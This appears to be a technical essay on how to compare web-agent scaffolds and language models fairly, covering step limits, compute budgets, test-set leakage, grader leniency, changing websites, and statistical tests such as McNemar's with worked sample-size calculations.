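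Page format became more important for some newer models, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained heavily from full HTML on WorkArena. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2025 results compare the same two scaffolds, Browser-Use and SeeAct, across models, though the models are only months apart. Browser-Use's advantage was smaller with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but SeeAct's advantage was about the same with GPT-5 as with o3.

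## What a fair comparison of scaffolds and models requires

When researchers compare scaffolds or models, they often also change the step limit, the grader or the list of tasks, and any difference this makes looks like an effect of the scaffold or the model. These effects are hard to separate. For example, GPT-5 scores up to 23 points higher than GPT-5.1 on WorkArena L1, even though it is the older model.

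### GPT-5 at 79.1%, GPT-5.1 at 55.8%

GPT-5 completed 79.1% of the 330 tasks when jaiswala ran it in GenericAgent, AgentLab's default agent. Enomoto and colleagues also used AgentLab, and their GPT-5.1 agent completed 55.8% with the accessibility tree and 73.3% with HTML. Their setup differed from jaiswala's in several settings besides the model.

| Setting | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | 30 | 15 |
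| History | All past actions and reasoning | None |
| Page format | Tree, with visible and clickable elements marked | Tree, or HTML with styling |
| Prompt length | At most 40,000 tokens | 56,653 on average with HTML |
| Reasoning effort | Not listed | High |

The step limit is the most obvious possible explanation. jaiswala noted that the GPT-5 run departed from the leaderboard's protocol by using a higher limit. GPT-5 mini was limited to 15 steps and scored 60.6%. The normal limit is also unclear, since Enomoto and colleagues call 15 the framework's default, while Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list 30 for this benchmark.

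History seems to matter less. Including nine earlier pages raised GPT-5.1's score with the tree by only 3.0 points. However, GenericAgent supplies past reasoning instead of past pages, and past reasoning might help more.

Both studies also ran two open models with the tree, and jaiswala lists no change to the step limit for them.

| Model | GenericAgent | Enomoto and colleagues, low effort | Enomoto and colleagues, high effort |
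|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.9% | 33.6% | 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.5% | 20.0% | 46.4% |

Compared with their high-effort scores, one of these two models did 4.2 points better in GenericAgent and the other did 7.9 points worse, so GenericAgent's prompt and history probably don't add 20 points for every model. That makes the extra steps a more likely cause of GPT-5's lead. They are probably not the only cause, because Claude Sonnet 4 in GenericAgent, without extra steps, beat the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the tree by 10.9 points.

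The saved records of the GPT-5 run could show how much the higher step limit mattered. Counting every task the agent completed after step 15 as a failure would give GPT-5's score at the lower limit of 15 steps without a new run, as long as the prompt did not mention the limit.

### Budgets that only look equal

Two agents with the same step limit can still have different compute budgets. Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude models 4,096 reasoning tokens at "high" effort, but OpenAI does not disclose what "high" means for its models, so the two settings may allow different amounts of computation.

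Retries also affect the comparison. AgentLab automatically relaunches tasks that end in a system error, up to three times, while other software might not retry after the same error. Extra attempts can raise scores substantially. MolmoWeb gained 25.2 points from four attempts and a judge.

### Knowing the test in advance

Some scaffolds include knowledge of the benchmark's websites. The best-known case is SteP, which has 14 handwritten strategies for WebArena. Newer agents do something similar. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes an agent that received short starting prompts for each category of WebArena task. Steel.dev notes that ColorBrowserAgent, which runs on GPT-5 and ranks near the top of its WebArena list, is part of a framework that also generates prior knowledge about the sites.

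A company that builds an agent for its own website has good reason to include such knowledge. But including it makes a comparison with a general agent unfair, because the gain may come from the notes and disappear on any other site. The BrowserGym leaderboard sensibly requires each entry to declare whether the agent is specific to the benchmark, whether its developers tuned it on that benchmark, and whether they followed the evaluation protocol.

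A scaffold that contains part of the test is a worse problem. Kapoor and colleagues found one in the official code of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One of its agents shows the model worked examples, and the file of examples for the airline tasks included some from the test set. The scores alone would not have revealed this. They discovered it only after spending about $1,000 on runs, when they used a language model to search the logs, and they threw out every result from that scaffold.

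Agents can also find benchmark answers online. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in AssistantBench where an agent came across the correct answer in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper. At least two of these did not inflate the score, because the agent saw the answer but did not use it. The answers to AssistantBench's 181 test questions are hidden, but the answers to its 33 development questions are public, and HAL used a public set of 33.

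### Crashes, blocked pages and swapped models

An agent may also fail because its browser crashes or a website blocks it. Kapoor and colleagues flagged such barriers in 56.4% of the failed AssistantBench runs and 2.3% of the successful ones. That contrast exaggerates the effect, because they flagged only runs that ended without a final answer, which can hardly succeed. Still, the 56.4% figure suggests that more than half of the failures involved some breakdown.

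Whether to count a breakdown against the scaffold depends on its cause. If a scaffold often crashes its own browser, its users will have the same problem, so the failures belong in its score. A model provider's request limit is different, because it could affect any agent running at that hour. Blocking by websites falls in between. In the data collection for Fara-7B, a commercial browser-hosting service raised the share of successful flight searches from 3% to 11%, with no change to the model.

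The scaffold and the benchmark can also give conflicting instructions. AssistantBench told agents to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information. HAL's scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold and explained what was missing, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

Even the model may change during a study. Together AI, which hosts open models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name on the day it was released. OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts, could by default send one request to a compressed copy of a model and the next to a more heavily compressed copy. A researcher who tested one scaffold in the spring and another in the summer might have tested two different models without knowing it.

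### Graders

Miyai and colleagues describe three ways that WebArena checks written answers. The answer must match the reference exactly, contain it, or be judged equivalent by a language model. An agent can easily pass the second check by accident. For example, an agent that lists every order number on a page will pass because the right one is in the list.

Papers have also used different language models to judge the answers. BrowserGym's version of WebArena uses GPT-3.5, Miyai and colleagues used GPT-4o for their chore tasks on the same sites, and *Surfer 2* used a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges. Scores from different papers may therefore differ even if the agents gave identical answers.

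A little algebra shows what an imperfect grader does to a comparison. Suppose it accepts a share *a* of the real successes and a share *b* of the failures. An agent with a true success rate *p* then gets the score

q = a·p + b·(1 − p)

If *a* and *b* are the same for both agents, the grader shrinks the measured gap between them. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, a true gap of 20 points becomes 14. A grader that is more lenient toward one agent, perhaps because that agent's final summaries sound more convincing, is a more serious problem. Suppose two agents both have a true success rate of 60% and *a* is still 0.9 for both, but the grader accepts 10% of one agent's failures and 30% of the other's. Their scores will be 58% and 66%. The grader alone would produce this apparent 8-point scaffold effect, and adding more tasks would only make it look more certain.

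WebArena-Verified is an attempt to repair the original WebArena benchmark, in which Yang and colleagues had to correct the graders for about 80 tasks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the new version as having audited tasks and reference answers, and graders that always give the same result for the same run.

A stricter grader can still favour one kind of scaffold. WebArena-Verified passes some tasks only if the browser sent a particular network request. An agent that gets the same result through the site's programming interface never sends that request, so it fails. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares such an agent with one that uses the browser. To treat both alike, the study went back to checking the answer or the final state of the site. Its main comparison covers 581 tasks.

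Checking results by hand is feasible on a smaller benchmark. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) manually reviewed all 165 tasks in a reduced version of WebArena. It also broke the tasks into smaller goals and recorded verified progress after each action, which can show where an agent went wrong.

### Websites that change

Live websites change their layouts and vary by country, language and advertisement, so Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that two agents can see different pages during the same task. Tasks can also become unanswerable when pages are removed. *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live sites, and dropped every question whose evidence had vanished from the web, leaving 420.

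Self-hosted benchmarks have this problem too. *Web$hell* covers only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 needed could not be downloaded.

Dropping impossible tasks is reasonable, but it raises the success rate. Steel.dev lists a self-reported WebVoyager result of 610 out of 615 tasks, or 99.2%, for an agent running on Claude Fable 5. Out of the original 643 tasks, 610 successes would be 94.9%. A four-point lead over an older agent could therefore come entirely from being scored on fewer tasks.

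### When the scaffold does the model's work

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, from September 2026, describes a more extreme problem. Its main benchmark, ComtradeBench, asks an agent to collect trade records from a faulty data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the records itself, so the model had almost nothing to decide. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

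The grader was just as uninformative, because it checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report of its work, but not the records. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

The study then changed the scaffold and the grader separately. With the original scaffold, each of the seven models scored 0.987 under the original grader and 1.000 under a new grader that checked the records. The table shows how four of them scored when they had to do the work themselves, with five runs per cell.

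| Model | Original grader | Records checked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

The differences between models appeared in full only when the model did the work itself and the grader checked the records. The paper treats the original scaffold as a fault, and it is one if the goal is to rank models. But the scaffold is excellent for someone who just needs the records, since Llama 3.3 70B got perfect results with it and failed completely without it. For that purpose, the lack of difference between models is a useful finding.

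The paper's other test of scaffolds used the four that come with τ-bench, which tests customer service rather than web browsing. Changing only the scaffold changed one model's score by up to 0.267 and also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a scaffold where the model acts directly, but came last in one where the model reasons before each action.

This is weak evidence of a real reversal. Each combination ran on only 15 tasks, so the 0.267 difference amounts to four tasks, and it is the largest of 18 comparisons (six pairs of scaffolds for each of three models). None of the paper's significance tests found a difference, and the paper reports that repeating a run could change the scores by about as much. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%, while differences between tasks accounted for nearly all the rest. One of the four scaffolds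 was also of the type in which Kapoor and colleagues found leaked examples. If the study used the airline tasks, the leak may have affected that scaffold's scores.

### A protocol

A comparison that avoids most of these problems would work as follows.

1. **Run every model in every scaffold.** A missing combination hides the interaction. Two scaffolds are enough to compare those two, but a claim about models in general needs more.
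2. **Set equal budgets in tokens or money.** A step can be one click or a whole program, so a step limit alone is not enough. Reporting success at several budgets also shows whether one agent is better or merely keeps going longer.
3. **Tune on separate tasks.** Each combination should get the same amount of tuning, including the plain baseline. WebArena's tasks should be split by template. If a template has four tasks and a researcher assigns tasks to two halves at random, a test task has a seven in eight chance of having a near-copy among the tuning tasks.
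4. **Give every agent the same knowledge of the sites**, or none, and search the logs for leaked answers.
5. **Run the agents side by side.** On live sites, each task should go to all the agents within a short time and from the same location. AgentLab can also replay an old run's actions and show how the pages have changed since.
6. **Use one grader**, and have people check a sample of each agent's accepted and rejected runs without knowing which agent produced them.
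7. **Decide in advance which faults justify a rerun.** The report should give the scores with and without the broken runs. In Starace's experiment, that choice moved one gap from 28 points to 14.
8. **Repeat the runs and publish the result of every task.** Other researchers need the individual results for a paired test.

### How many tasks

Suppose a developer wants to detect an improvement from 50% to 55%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If each scaffold runs on its own sample of tasks, the number of tasks per scaffold is

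n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,562

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. No web benchmark discussed here has that many tasks.

Running both scaffolds on the same tasks helps a lot, because a hard task is hard for both. What matters then is d, the share of tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds:

n ≈ 7.85 × d / (p₂ − p₁)²

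If d is 20%, the developer needs about 628 tasks. If d is 31%, as it was for the two scaffolds with equal scores on CORE-Bench, the developer needs about 970. The next table solves the formulas for the smallest difference that one run per scaffold would reliably detect, for success rates near 50%. The figures for the two smallest benchmarks are rough.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Same tasks, 20% disagreement | Separate samples of tasks |
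|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (HAL's set) | 33 | 22 points | 34 points |
| WebGames | 53 | 17 points | 27 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 7.2 points | 11.4 points |
| WorkArena L1 | 330 | 6.9 points | 10.9 points |
| WebArena | 812 | 4.4 points | 7.0 points |

Many of the gains that researchers report for a single component are smaller than this.

Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about twice as many tasks as detecting a scaffold effect of the same size, or 1,256 in this example, because an interaction combines the noise of two scaffold effects. This is a practical obstacle for the matching view, which depends on interactions.

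Repeating the runs reduces the noise from luck but not from the choice of tasks. Suppose half the variance in the example comes from luck. With three runs per task, the developer would need 419 tasks instead of 628, but 1,257 runs per scaffold instead of 628. Adding new tasks, when they exist, therefore reduces noise more per run than repeating old ones. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their combinations only once because of the cost.

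### A paired test

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two agents on the same tasks. Here are invented results for scaffolds A and B on 330 tasks.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| **A fails** | 41 | 109 | 150 |
| **Total** | 201 | 129 | 330 |

A completes 54.5% of the tasks and B completes 60.9%. The test ignores the 269 tasks on which they agree, since these don't help to show which is better. If the scaffolds were equally good, the other 61 should split about evenly, but they split 41 to 20. The test statistic is

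χ² = (41 − 20)² / (41 + 20) = 7.23

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time. The estimated gain is 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 11.0. Someone who had only the two percentages and treated them as separate samples would get a p-value of 0.10 and might conclude that B was no better.

Published totals are sometimes enough to test a difference, because they limit how many tasks can have different outcomes under the two conditions. GPT-5.1 completed 184 WorkArena tasks with the tree and 242 with HTML. Even if the outcomes had differed on 234 tasks, the most those totals allow, χ² would be 14.4, with a p-value of about 0.0002. So the 17.5-point gain from HTML is statistically significant whichever tasks each format completed.

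But McNemar's test assumes that the tasks are independent, and WorkArena L1 has only 33 types of task with ten variants each. A scaffold that handles list filters badly will fail many of the variants together. If the correlation within a type is 0.2, the 330 tasks carry about as much information as

330 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 118

independent ones. In the invented example, χ² falls from 7.23 to 2.58 and the p-value rises from 0.007 to 0.11, so the evidence for B largely disappears. The result for HTML holds up better, with a p-value of about 0.02. A safer method is to swap the labels A and B at random for whole types at a time, recompute the gain thousands of times, and see how often it is as large as the real one.

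### Cost beside accuracy

A difference in cost may be clearer than a difference in accuracy. On HAL's *AssistantBench Leaderboard*, o3 scored 38.81% for $15.15 and GPT-5 scored 35.23% for $41.69, both in Browser-Use. The accuracy gap is about one task out of 33, from a single run of each, so it is no reason to prefer o3. But GPT-5 cost nearly three times as much, and it would still have cost more if HAL's accounting error had doubled GPT-5's figure and left o3's correct.

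The cost per task's worth of credit is $1.18 for o3 and $3.59 for GPT-5. These figures leave out discounts for cached prompts. Those discounts reduce costs more for scaffolds that repeat a long history at every step, so including them could change which of two scaffolds is cheaper.
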